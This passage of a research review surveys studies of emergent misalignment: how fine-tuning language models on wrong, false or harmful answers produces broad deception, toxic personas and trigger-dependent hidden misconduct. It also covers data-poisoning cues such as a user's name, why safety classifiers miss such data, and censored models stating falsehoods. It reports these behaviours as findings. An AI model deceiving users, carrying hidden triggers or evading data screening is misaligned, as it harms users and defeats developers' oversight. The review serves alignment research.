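Hu and colleagues also used DeceptionBench, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. A reply counts as deceptive if the reasoning agrees with the model's belief but the final answer contradicts it. Llama deceived in 34.46% of cases after severely wrong medical training and 22.16% after correct training. The rate before any fine-tuning was 26.94%, so part of the gap comes from correct training lowering the rate. The test has only 180 items. The pattern was weaker in Qwen2.5, which deceived in 22.78% of cases after severely wrong training, 17.78% after correct training, and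 15.64% after subtly wrong training.

In a separate test, training on wrong data made both Llama and Qwen2.5 less likely to correctly respond "I don't know" to questions that have no answer. Training on unfamiliar facts has a similar effect.

Small amounts of bad data changed the honesty scores. Hu and colleagues mixed bad medical advice into 10,000 ordinary instruction examples. With a share of 1%, Qwen2.5's provided-facts score was 25% lower than the original model's and more than 30% lower than that of a model trained only on the clean data. Llama scored 62.8 with clean data, 50.4 with 1% bad data and 43.1 with 2%. Its score before fine-tuning was 47.8, so the 1% result was slightly higher than the original, although the paper's text reports a decline of 8%. The clean control matters because clean data alone cut Llama's score on the statistics part from 70.8 to 29.2, and adding 1% bad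 advice did not change it further.

Open malice seems to need more bad data than dishonesty does. Wang and colleagues saw it in GPT-4o when 25% of the health answers were wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differ, but a developer who checks only for malicious answers could miss that a model has become less honest. Training a model to be dishonest can also lead to other misconduct. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2026) trained models to mislead users on chosen topics while staying accurate on others, and the models became more likely to produce hate speech and stereotypes.

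### Why the misconduct is broad

Most explanations are versions of the persona account, in which training selects among characters that the model has already learned. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers. They then added each feature to the original model to see which caused misconduct.

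The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misconduct. Several of the next strongest features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. On this account, acting as a character who gives bad advice makes each wrong training answer more probable, so training strengthens that character in the model, along with the character's other behavior. Some of the o3-mini models mentioned such a character in their written reasoning, for example a "bad boy persona".

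Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), whose training sets Hu and colleagues used, work with a similar idea they call persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, and researchers can use it to monitor or control the trait.

Different kinds of bad data also seem to act through the same internal mechanisms. Earlier work had found similar misalignment directions in separately trained models, and a direction from one model could suppress misconduct in another. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads involved. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on one kind of bad advice, and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original model along the misalignment direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five for every copy.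 They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output.

| Training data | Misaligned answers (%) | Top five heads replaced (%) | Random heads replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same pairs of replies, which the medical model had written. This probably made the rankings look more alike. The replacement test doesn't depend on that overlap and is stronger evidence, though it used only nine prompts and one small base model.

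Costa and Vicente think that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. They had models answer a morality questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Across the four model families, a measure of how consistently each character repeated its answers fell by 75% with insecure code and by 60% with secure code. Most of the drop therefore comes with any fine-tuning, and only the rest can be due to the bad answers.

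None of this explains why a model doesn't learn to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise. Other researchers, whom Costa and Vicente cite, argue that training reaches broad misalignment more easily. A plausible reason is that the narrow lesson has two parts, giving bad advice and giving it only in medicine. If every training example is medical, learning the second part does nothing to lower the loss. The results on mixed data, below, fit this reasoning well, because models do learn to limit the bad behavior when the data show where it stops.

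### Separating falsehood from harm

Bad medical advice is both false and harmful, so training a model on it can't show whether the falsehood or the harmfulness causes misconduct in other fields. Other datasets separate the two, at least roughly.

| Training answers | False? | Harmful? | Effect on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | Yes | Yes | Broad misconduct |
| Insecure code, unrequested | Not stated as fact, but the flaw is concealed | Yes | Broad misconduct |
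| Wrong mathematics | Yes | Only in failing the user | Broad misconduct |
| "Evil" numbers such as 666 and 1488 | No | Only by association | Misconduct, when questions resemble the training data |
| Obsolete bird names | Outdated | No | A nineteenth-century outlook |

The last row comes from work by Betley and colleagues in December 2025 on what they call weird generalization. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), they trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests to name a bird with 208 obsolete names from an 1838 edition of Audubon's *Birds of America*. The model then behaved in general like a person of the nineteenth century. The effect was much weaker in open models.

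In another experiment from the same work, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions about personal details, such as a favourite composer, with answers that matched Hitler's biography ("Wagner"). Each answer was innocuous on its own. The questions shared an unusual format, and the training data also included 3,000 ordinary examples. When questioned in that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of unrelated questions.

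A model's whole outlook can therefore shift even when the training data contains nothing harmful, and nothing false except the pretence about who is speaking. It is harder to tell whether false answers can cause such a shift without being harmful. Training on wrong mathematics made GPT-4o about as misaligned as training on wrong health advice, which suggests that the answers need not be dangerous. But a wrong answer still lets down a person who wanted help with a sum, and the model may learn to let users down rather than to say false things. Training on harmless false answers, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, comes closer to isolating the effect of falsehood.

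The internal features that produce falsehood and harm are partly separate. Adding the toxic-persona feature to GPT-4o made it recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, while adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did. Models trained on different kinds of wrong answers also misbehaved in different ways. For example, those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on wrong advice more often gave harmful advice. Because "misaligned" covers several kinds of behavior, a single score doesn't show which of them a dataset has caused.

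### Misconduct that waits for a cue

Developers rarely train on bad answers alone. Mixing in good answers, or training on good answers afterwards, seems to solve the problem of misconduct in other fields. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by training on insecure code and realigned it with only about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, though it left the model more likely to keep writing insecure code.

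Dubiński and colleagues found that such remedies can hide the misconduct instead of removing it. They found this by repeating the standard questions with a reminder of the training data, such as a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string. They call this hidden misconduct conditional misalignment.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, standard questions (%) | With a reminder of the training data (%) |
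|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | near 0 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0 | 7.1 |

The fourth row qualifies the result of one of the original controls. In GPT-4.1, the request for insecure code confined the misconduct to prompts with a similar educational framing rather than preventing it. GPT-4o showed almost no misconduct on such prompts (0.3%). The third row is more reassuring, because good training after the bad data left very little misconduct even with the reminder.

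A prompt can trigger misconduct by sharing a subject with the harmful training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes containing poison and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions safely, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, was no lower than the original model's. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for boredom on a road trip. The misconduct was limited to prompts related to fish, but it extended beyond recipes.

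Adding good training data can even strengthen an effect that depends on a trigger. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests to name a bird, each preceded by the name Michael and answered with an obsolete bird name. The model then gave nineteenth-century answers to 8.1% of general questions from Michael. When they added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, answered with bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other users.

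They explain this with a regression model, which in outline predicts the trait y from two features, the task (naming a bird) and the trigger (the name Michael):

$$y = w_{\text{task}}\,x_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}}\,x_{\text{trigger}}$$

The task and the trigger always appear together in the original 600 examples, so the data determine only the sum of their weights, and on their account training puts most of that sum on the task. The added examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait. They push the task's weight to zero, so the trigger's weight has to account for all of the trait. A question from Michael about another subject then brings out the trait. Testing suspect data on its own can therefore badly underestimate its effect in a mixture.

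### Changing what a bad answer implies

Inoculation prompting deliberately uses the idea behind the educational control. During training, the developer adds a system prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model can attribute it to the instruction rather than to its own character. Models trained on the insecure-code data with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" misbehave less when tested without the prompt than models trained without it. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models.

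The protection depends on the prompt at the time of use. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, inoculated in this way, gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler answers with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character. Most copies then almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so nearly every time when that instruction was restored. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also led them to give the name in a substantial share of replies.

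Training a model on its own outputs reduces this problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and truthful answers to everything else. Under the same prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions if another model had written the wrong answers, and to 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. After training on its own wrong answers, the model gave no misaligned answers under differently worded prompts.

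Training a model on stories about bad conduct may have less lasting effects than training it to behave badly. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an experiment on a model the size of o4-mini. After the model's original training, OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to misbehave, a second on the same number about AIs that behave well, and a third on neither set. OpenAI then trained all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training.

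On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed in the expected order. In ordinary conversation and in tasks where the model acts on its own, the differences mostly disappeared. The copies trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the third copy in conversation, and on one test the copy that had read about misbehaving AIs did best. OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment failures more salient to the model, whichever way the stories ended, but it has not ruled out that the models had learned to recognise tests. The documents were mostly fiction, news and lectures about other AIs, so the model never practised giving a bad answer to a user. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of reading such documents than about the effects of training a model to give bad answers.

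## Answers the model itself disbelieves

A wrong answer to a trivia question harms nobody, but a model trained to give one must state something it disbelieves if it can already answer correctly. In 2026, two groups trained models on harmless falsehoods. One found misconduct that increased with the model's disbelief, while the other found almost no difference between models trained on false answers and models trained on true ones.

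### Five levels of wrongness

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The model itself wrote the answers when instructed to be wrong, then rewrote each one three times to make it worse. GPT-4.1-mini rated every version for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted them into five levels, with 1,672 questions at each. They removed the instructions before training.

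The examples below come from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that went through the same process. In the arithmetic problem, the correct answer is 108 (90% of half of 240).

| Level | Arithmetic problem | Where would you go to see the Eiffel Tower? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct working, then a final answer of 110 | Madrid |
| 3 | Takes the starting amount as 360 and answers 324 | London |
| 5 | Changes 90% to 10%, then multiplies 480 by 0.5 and answers 240 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

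The levels mean different things in different fields. A level 1 answer in arithmetic is almost right, but in geography "Madrid" is just as false as "London". The ratings also depend more on the quality of the reasoning than on the size of the error, since 324 is further from 108 than 240 is.

To measure belief, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions whose six options were the true answer and one wrong answer from each level. They rotated the order of the options and recorded the probability the model gave to each. They also used a truth probe.

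In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. The less probable the original model had found a level's answers, the more the trained model misbehaved. In every field, this correlation was stronger than 0.8 on the open-ended questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. It was stronger than 0.7 on a second set, named after the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), from a reproduction of Anthropic's research on reward hacking. Each correlation is based on only five levels, so no single one is strong evidence. But the slope on the first set was similar in all four fields, and the researchers reproduced the relationship in Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-4-31B.

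General damage to the model doesn't seem to explain the misconduct. Scores on the MMLU exam mostly held up. They dropped modestly at some trivia levels, but the drop did not track how wrong the answers were. Qwen2.5-7B had already stopped refusing harmful requests at level 1, but its misconduct kept increasing at higher levels. This is further evidence that losing refusals and becoming broadly misaligned are separate effects.

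Older experiments found much more damage from training against existing knowledge. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) found that updates contradicting what GPT-2 XL had learned destroyed much of its unrelated knowledge, even when the model failed to learn the new facts. Its accuracy on old facts stayed high after updates that contradicted nothing it had learned. These results may differ from the Qwen results because of the size of the models or the choice of tests. Research on knowledge editing found that MMLU can miss damage that more specific tests detect.

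### One false fact, taught in two ways

Developers are unlikely to train a model on thousands of absurd answers, but they might well update a single fact. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that trained the model on one fact at a time. They started with 20 candidates and kept the 12 for which a probe of the model before this training clearly ranked the true version above the false one. The other eight were events that happened after the model's original training data ended, so the model had no belief about them for the new training to contradict.

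For each fact, they wrote 120 questions that didn't assume either version, such as a request for travel advice or a school newsletter. Qwen3.6-27B answered them under three kinds of system prompt. The examples here are for the 2016 Brexit referendum.

| Dataset | What the system prompt told the model |
|---|---|
| True control | Leave won and Britain left the EU, and the model is completely confident of this |
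| Instructed-false | The model answers questions about Britain and the EU incorrectly, on the false claim that Remain won, and never admits that the claim is false |
| Immersive-false | Remain won, with an account of what followed, and the model knows this to be true |

The prompts were deleted before fine-tuning, so both false datasets consist of ordinary answers written as if Britain had never left. The answers cover the same questions at similar length.

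After training, the researchers measured how far the true version still outranked the false one. If s̄ is the average probe score for a set of statements, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts, the surviving belief in the truth is

$$m = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

A large positive value means the model still represents the true fact. A value near zero or below means the false fact has replaced it. All the models trained on false answers asserted the false fact when asked, so their answers alone could not distinguish these two cases.

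Among the instructed-false models, the more a model still believed the truth, the more it misbehaved, with a correlation of 0.96 on the original questions and 0.77 on the AISI set. The models that had fully come to believe the falsehood misbehaved least. Models trained on the true versions misbehaved at the same rate as the original model.

The model trained on the false claim about Pluto misbehaved more than its surviving belief predicted. The 0.96 figure seems to exclude Pluto, since the paper reports the same number without Pluto when it compares the two kinds of false data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues don't explain the exception. If the claim was that Pluto is still a planet, texts from before its 2006 demotion might have skewed the probe's reading, because the probe could be responding partly to how familiar a statement is. The model would then disbelieve the claim more than the probe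 suggests. Something other than surviving belief may also have added to the misconduct. One exception in 12 doesn't overturn the pattern, but it shows that the probe can't reliably predict the result of a particular update.

Immersive-false training caused less misconduct than instructed-false training for all 12 facts on the original questions and for 11 of the 12 on the AISI set, where the two were level for a fact about mitochondria. The gap was widest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost disappeared for three other facts, including one about the writer Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. Most immersive-false models ended with surviving belief below zero, meaning they represented the false version as the truer one.

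### Why screening the data does not reveal the risk

A developer would like to know before training which of two datasets will do more harm. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried several screening methods on seven of the facts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged no more than 2.25% of the answers in any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, asked to score harm, flagged no more than 1.25%. Both flagged more than 75% of the answers in datasets of bad medical and financial advice. (Llama Guard also flagged almost half of a dataset of prudent financial advice, so it was responding partly to the subject.)

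These filters failed because they look for harmful content, and a statement that Britain is in the EU contains none. A simple word-count classifier did distinguish the two false datasets with 89.3% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 59.6%, not far above chance, when it was trained on six facts and tested on the seventh. It had apparently learned words tied to each fact rather than anything that marks the more harmful version.

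Persona vectors came closer to predicting which dataset would cause more misconduct. When the untrained model processed the datasets, both false versions scored higher than their true controls for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the two false versions had similar scores, so the vectors distinguished false data from true without showing which false dataset would do more harm. The paper's account of the cause may explain this. If the harm depends on whether the model adopts the claim, the difference arises during training and can't be measured with the untrained model.

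Sycophancy was a partial exception, with instructed-false data scoring higher than immersive-false data on all seven facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are cautious about this result because the instructed-false prompt told the model to assert a claim without qualification, and the vector may have picked up that compliant tone. Nobody has yet tested whether sycophancy scores predict misconduct in data written another way. For now, the researchers recommend testing whether an updated model believes the new fact, as well as whether it can state it.

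### Does disbelief cause the misconduct?

Because the researchers chose how to teach each fact, the comparison between the two false datasets is good evidence that the way a falsehood is taught affects how much misconduct follows. It doesn't show that belief is the reason, because the researchers measured belief but did not control it. The results also suggest that belief is not the whole reason, since misconduct rose more slowly in the immersive-false models than in the instructed-false ones at the same level of surviving belief.

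Another explanation is that the instructed-false data teaches the model to follow the instruction used to produce it. Fine-tuning a model on answers it wrote under a prompt, with the prompt removed, teaches it to behave as if the prompt were still there. Here the prompt told the model to deceive people and hide the deception. Wang and colleagues raised a similar possibility about earlier work, where the training answers also came from a model told to be wrong. Their reward-trained models became misaligned without such answers, so learning from such a prompt can't be the only cause of misconduct, but it could still explain the difference between the two datasets. An experiment could test this by keeping the instructed-false prompt and varying how firmly the model believes the fact beforehand.

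In the five-level experiment, disbelief is hard to separate from surprise because the researchers measured the original model's belief in a wrong answer by the probability it gave that answer. Improbable answers produce a high loss and tend to change the weights more. Dubiński and colleagues, whose trivia questions Villegas-Suarez and colleagues reused, trained two models on wrong answers and found that triggered misconduct increased as the training answers became less probable to the model. A control trained on true but surprising answers would help distinguish the effect of disbelief from that of surprise. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a true update that contradicts a model's knowledge looks the same to the model as a falsehood, but all their updates were false.

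The belief measures also conflict. After training on the worst answers, the model still gave more probability to the true option in multiple-choice questions. But the probe separated true answers from wrong ones less as the training answers got worse. By the probe's measure, the most misaligned models in this experiment had kept the least belief in the truth, which is the opposite of the probe result in the single-fact experiment.

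Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe both results as "internal inconsistency", but the probe's results conflict with the multiple-choice probabilities in the first experiment and with the model's statements in the second. A theory in which disbelief causes misconduct needs to specify which measure counts as belief, and why that measure should differ between the experiments.

The probe could be misleading in the first experiment. Jayabahu showed that a probe may track the answer a task prescribes instead of the truth, and these models had learned to treat wrong answers as prescribed. Misalignment may also change how a model represents truth. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on bad medical advice and found that the truth direction had rotated substantially (a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original). Statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people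 responsible moved 28% of the way from the model's average score for false statements to its average for true ones. Neutral falsehoods hardly moved, so the shift may not explain what happened to wrong sums, but it shows that a change in the probe can accompany misconduct without causing it.

Models from the same paper could be used for an easy test of the disbelief theory. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have believed that light travels through an ether. The models stated such claims fluently but still represented them as false. When challenged, they defended the claims only 14% of the time, whereas the model trained on bad medical advice defended 56% of the false claims it was tested on. The role-playing models therefore asserted things they disbelieved, but in an obvious role. The paper compared the models' beliefs, not their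 conduct. If the role-playing models behaved well on the standard misalignment questions, disbelief alone could not be enough to cause misconduct.

Giving a model a belief doesn't necessarily control what it learns later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents which said that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model passed tests of belief that included debate and questions about consequences. The researchers then rewarded it for cheating on coding problems. It became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Inoculation prompting with a similar message prevented the misconduct in models that had not read the documents.

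That belief was about how to judge conduct, whereas the Brexit belief is about an event, so the result doesn't contradict the advantage of immersive-false training. But it weakens the assumption that a model that passes belief tests is safe to train further. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents work better for creating a new association than for overriding an old one, and an update that contradicts something the model already knows has to override an old one.

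Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is an obvious next test. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only question-and-answer training with LoRA, and even their immersive-false data consists of answers the assistant gives to users. With SDF, the model would be trained on documents describing the false world, without practising false answers. If misconduct arises because the model still believes the truth, SDF should cause little misconduct for plausible claims, which models come to believe, and more for egregious ones. If misconduct comes from practising false answers, SDF should cause little in either case.

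Censorship is also untested in this design. Looking for a single cause may be a mistake. Domingues and colleagues describe three rival explanations for emergent misalignment, based on a latent persona, the intent implied by the data, and properties of the training process. They note that researchers can't test these explanations against one another while the work on each uses different models and training setups.

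### False guesses about a writer's gender

Two other researchers tested whether a model becomes dishonest in general when it learns to give answers that conflict with what it knows. Their test case was the user's gender, which a model can usually infer from a passage of the user's writing, even though it may claim to have no personal information about the user when asked directly.

The researchers gave 400 blog posts to Qwen 2.5 32B and asked it to reason from the text about each author's gender and commit to an answer. Compared with the recorded genders, its answers were wrong for 29% of the posts. The researchers then built matched sets of training data from its responses in two ways.

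| Method | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Responses that reached the right gender | Responses that reached the wrong gender |
| Overwrite | 284 responses that reached the right gender | The same 284 responses, with only the final answer reversed |

In the overwritten version, a response might cite evidence that the writer was a woman and conclude "male". The reasoning is identical in the true and false versions, so any difference in results must come from the final answer.

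The researchers then looked for dishonesty on unrelated subjects, with tests covering questions censored in China, false premises, common misconceptions, social bias, sycophancy, honesty under pressure (the MASK test) and conduct in simulated tasks. Training on true answers and training on false ones had nearly the same effects. On the censorship questions, training on each of the four datasets reduced pro-government framing by about 14 percentage points, whether the answers were true or false. Without the true versions, this reduction might have looked like an effect of training on falsehoods. The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 3 27B. Reinforcement learning and preference training on matched pairs gave similar results.

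In a related experiment on withholding, the model might infer in its private reasoning that a user asking for help with an algebra exam was a teenager, but leave this out of its reply. Claude rewrote such replies either to reveal the inference or to keep it hidden. Training on one version rather than the other made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that teaching a model to leave something unsaid doesn't make it dishonest elsewhere. However, leaving out a student's age while tutoring isn't a refusal, and few people would call it concealment.

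The researchers also tried to make the contradiction stronger. They sampled 16 responses per post and kept 34 that were persuasive but wrong. A probe of the model's activations from before it began to reason recovered the true gender for 74% of these. Training on these responses had the largest effect of any version, and only this version increased pro-government framing on the censorship questions. MASK scores did not change, and the researchers did not run all the other tests. Telling the model in the prompt that it was playing a deceiver had no consistent effect.

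The 74% represents only 25 of 34 responses, and some of the 34 were probably honest mistakes, so this is a small and imperfect sample of knowing falsehoods. Because the researchers trained the probe on the authors' real genders, its result shows that the activations contained evidence about gender, but not that the model had reached a conclusion from that evidence.

### What could reconcile the results

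The two groups' experiments differ in almost everything except that the answers were false.

| | Five levels of wrongness | One false fact | Gender guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| How blatant the falsehood is | From minor slips to absurdities | Contradicts an established fact | One of two plausible answers |
| Original belief in the truth | Stronger against the worse answers | Strong, by selection | Right for 71% of posts |
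| Amount of false data | 1,672 questions per level | 120 questions and at least 400 answers | About 116, 284 or 34 responses |
| Form of the answers | Short and confident | Varied in length, but always confident | Reasoning that ends in a forced choice |
| Main tests | Open-ended questions and the AISI set | The same | Censorship, honesty, bias and simulated tasks |

Strength of belief probably explains much of the difference. The wrong responses in the filter method are the model's own mistakes, so training on them may not contradict any belief. Even when the model guesses correctly, it has little reason to be certain. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues would predict little misconduct from such data, and they excluded facts on which the model had no clear belief. The null results are therefore compatible with their theory but don't support it.

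The overwritten responses are harder to explain this way because the text itself contains the contradiction. But the model could fit them with a simple rule of reasoning as usual and then reversing the last word. No equally simple rule would change an answer of Paris to a tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The reversal rule also has no obvious meaning outside guesses about gender.

How blatantly false an answer is may matter separately from how strongly the model disbelieves it. On the persona account, a wrong guess about a blogger reveals little about the speaker, especially when the user has asked for a definite answer despite uncertain evidence, whereas someone who confidently places the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico is joking or lying. Yet Wang and colleagues found that training on subtle errors misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than training on obvious ones, which were often as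 absurd as telling a person never to see a doctor. The result has a scoring problem, because models trained on obvious errors gave more satirical or absurd replies, which the graders treated as incoherent rather than misaligned. Those errors were also mostly bad advice, where a subtle mistake can suggest more malice than a ridiculous one. How blatant a falsehood is may therefore matter mainly when it is harmless.

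The small amount of data is a good reason to expect little from the 34 persuasive falsehoods, but a weaker reason to expect little from the overwritten set. That set has 284 responses, not many fewer than the 400 answers that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues sampled from each false-fact dataset for screening. The full datasets may be larger, though, and neither group varied the amount of data while keeping its content fixed.

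Reasoning in the training data could also have limited the effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers under a prompt that asked for them, then tested it with the same prompt. Misaligned answers fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included reasoning. That reasoning could give an innocent explanation for a wrong answer, such as that the user wanted one. The gender responses contain no such explanation, but they present evidence for each guess, which might make a false answer look like a misjudgement instead of a lie.

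The difference in tests may matter most, because the two groups used almost none of the same ones. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misaligned models gave more evil answers to prompts whose representations were closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A one-sentence reply about a landmark seems closer to a short open-ended question than a long analysis of a blog post does, though neither group measured this. Standard tests can also miss misconduct that appears only when the prompt contains a reminder of the training data. The tests after gender training covered more kinds of dishonesty but omitted the short questions on which the other models misbehaved most clearly.

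The easiest way to find out why the results disagree would be to swap the tests. If a model trained on overwritten gender guesses gave malicious answers to the short questions, or a model trained on absurd trivia stayed honest on MASK, the disagreement would mostly come from the difference in tests. If the results stayed the same, the next step would be to train on equal amounts of false data with the same form of answer, and vary only how strongly the model believed the truth beforehand. For now, the evidence that harmless falsehoods can cause broad misconduct is fairly strong for confident answers that contradict what a model clearly knows, and weak for plausible mistakes. It is plausible that disbelief itself causes the misconduct, but the belief measures conflict, which is a serious problem for that explanation.

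## Censored models that both refuse and state falsehoods

Researchers built most of the models described so far to study one kind of training, but some models in public use already both refuse and state falsehoods. When asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, open models from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax sometimes refuse, change the subject or state falsehoods, and occasionally answer correctly.

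*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the rules that apply to these models. Since August 2023, Chinese developers have had to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. The rules forbid, among other things, content that harms the nation's image. Refusing to answer and repeating the official account would presumably both comply, which may be why the models do both.

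### Choosing and scoring the questions

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) used these models to test methods of getting honest answers and detecting false ones. The researchers chose 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and Hong Kong, and had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions about each. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times. Another model scored each answer from 0 for misinformation to 100 for a correct answer, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using ten to tune their methods and the other 90 to test them.

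This scoring favours questions that produce falsehoods. A question that the model always refuses averages 50, while one that it answers falsely four times and correctly once averages 20. Casademunt and colleagues preferred such mixed results because an occasional correct answer suggests that the model has the knowledge. Because of this choice, their results can't show whether refusals or falsehoods are more common in ordinary use.

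To get reference facts, they sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini and split the answers into separate claims. They kept the claims that appeared at least three times and that a different model judged correct, which left over 1,500. For a question about what led to the detention of the dissident Liu Xiaobo in late 2008, the reference facts include that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms.

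Each model answered every test question ten times. An automatic grader first picked out complete refusals, which give no information on the subject. In the other replies, it marked each reference fact as mentioned, omitted or contradicted. Only a statement incompatible with the fact counted as a contradiction, so a vague reply that left out Charter 08 counted as an omission.

| Model | Refusals (%) | Replies that contradict a fact (%) | Facts mentioned in a reply, on average (%) |
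|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 6.4 | 36.6 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.6 | 45.4 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.1 | 37.6 | 14.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 19.6 | 43.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.0 | 43.8 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0 | 3.9 | 82.0 |

GPT-4.1 mini had an advantage because the facts came from its own answers. Letting the two Qwen3 models reason before answering barely changed how often they contradicted a fact.

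Omission matters as much as refusal and contradiction. Nearly half of DeepSeek-R1's replies neither refused nor contradicted a fact, but its average reply mentioned only 15% of the facts. Even across ten replies, it never mentioned 49% of them, compared with 9% for Qwen3-32B.

### Evidence that the knowledge survives

Repeated questioning recovers much of what a single reply leaves out. Over ten replies, Qwen3-32B stated a fact correctly more often than it contradicted it for 69% of the facts, compared with 26% for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Casademunt and colleagues then fine-tuned the smaller model on conversations in which an assistant truthfully says whether its last reply was honest. The smaller model's figure rose to 73%, although none of the conversations concerned China. The training data did not contain the missing facts, so the model must have learned them before the fine-tuning.

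Training on honesty in one area made the model more truthful in another, though the focus on honesty may not fully explain the improvement. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers also helped, as did filling the prompt with earlier questions and answers, even when these had nothing to do with truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of their methods work by disrupting the censorship rather than encouraging honesty. The content of the training answers still seems to matter, because the benefit of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions disappeared when DeepSeek rewrote the answers.

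No method removed every falsehood. For Qwen3-32B, the best method cut the share of replies that contradicted a fact from 36.6% to 16.9%. For DeepSeek-R1, the share fell further, from 37.6% to 5.6%, which is close to the rate for GPT-4.1 mini.

The censored models are also good at recognizing their own false replies. Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its own replies as if another model had written them, leaving out those that were hard to label. It flagged 81% of the untruthful replies and 8% of the truthful ones as untruthful. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, was 86%, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1 mini. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 83%, compared with 96% for GPT-4.1 mini on the same replies.

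The results depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they asked Qwen3-VL-8B directly whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements, it said yes after 21% of its untruthful replies and 52% of its truthful ones. So a model's failure to confess is poor evidence that it believes what it said.

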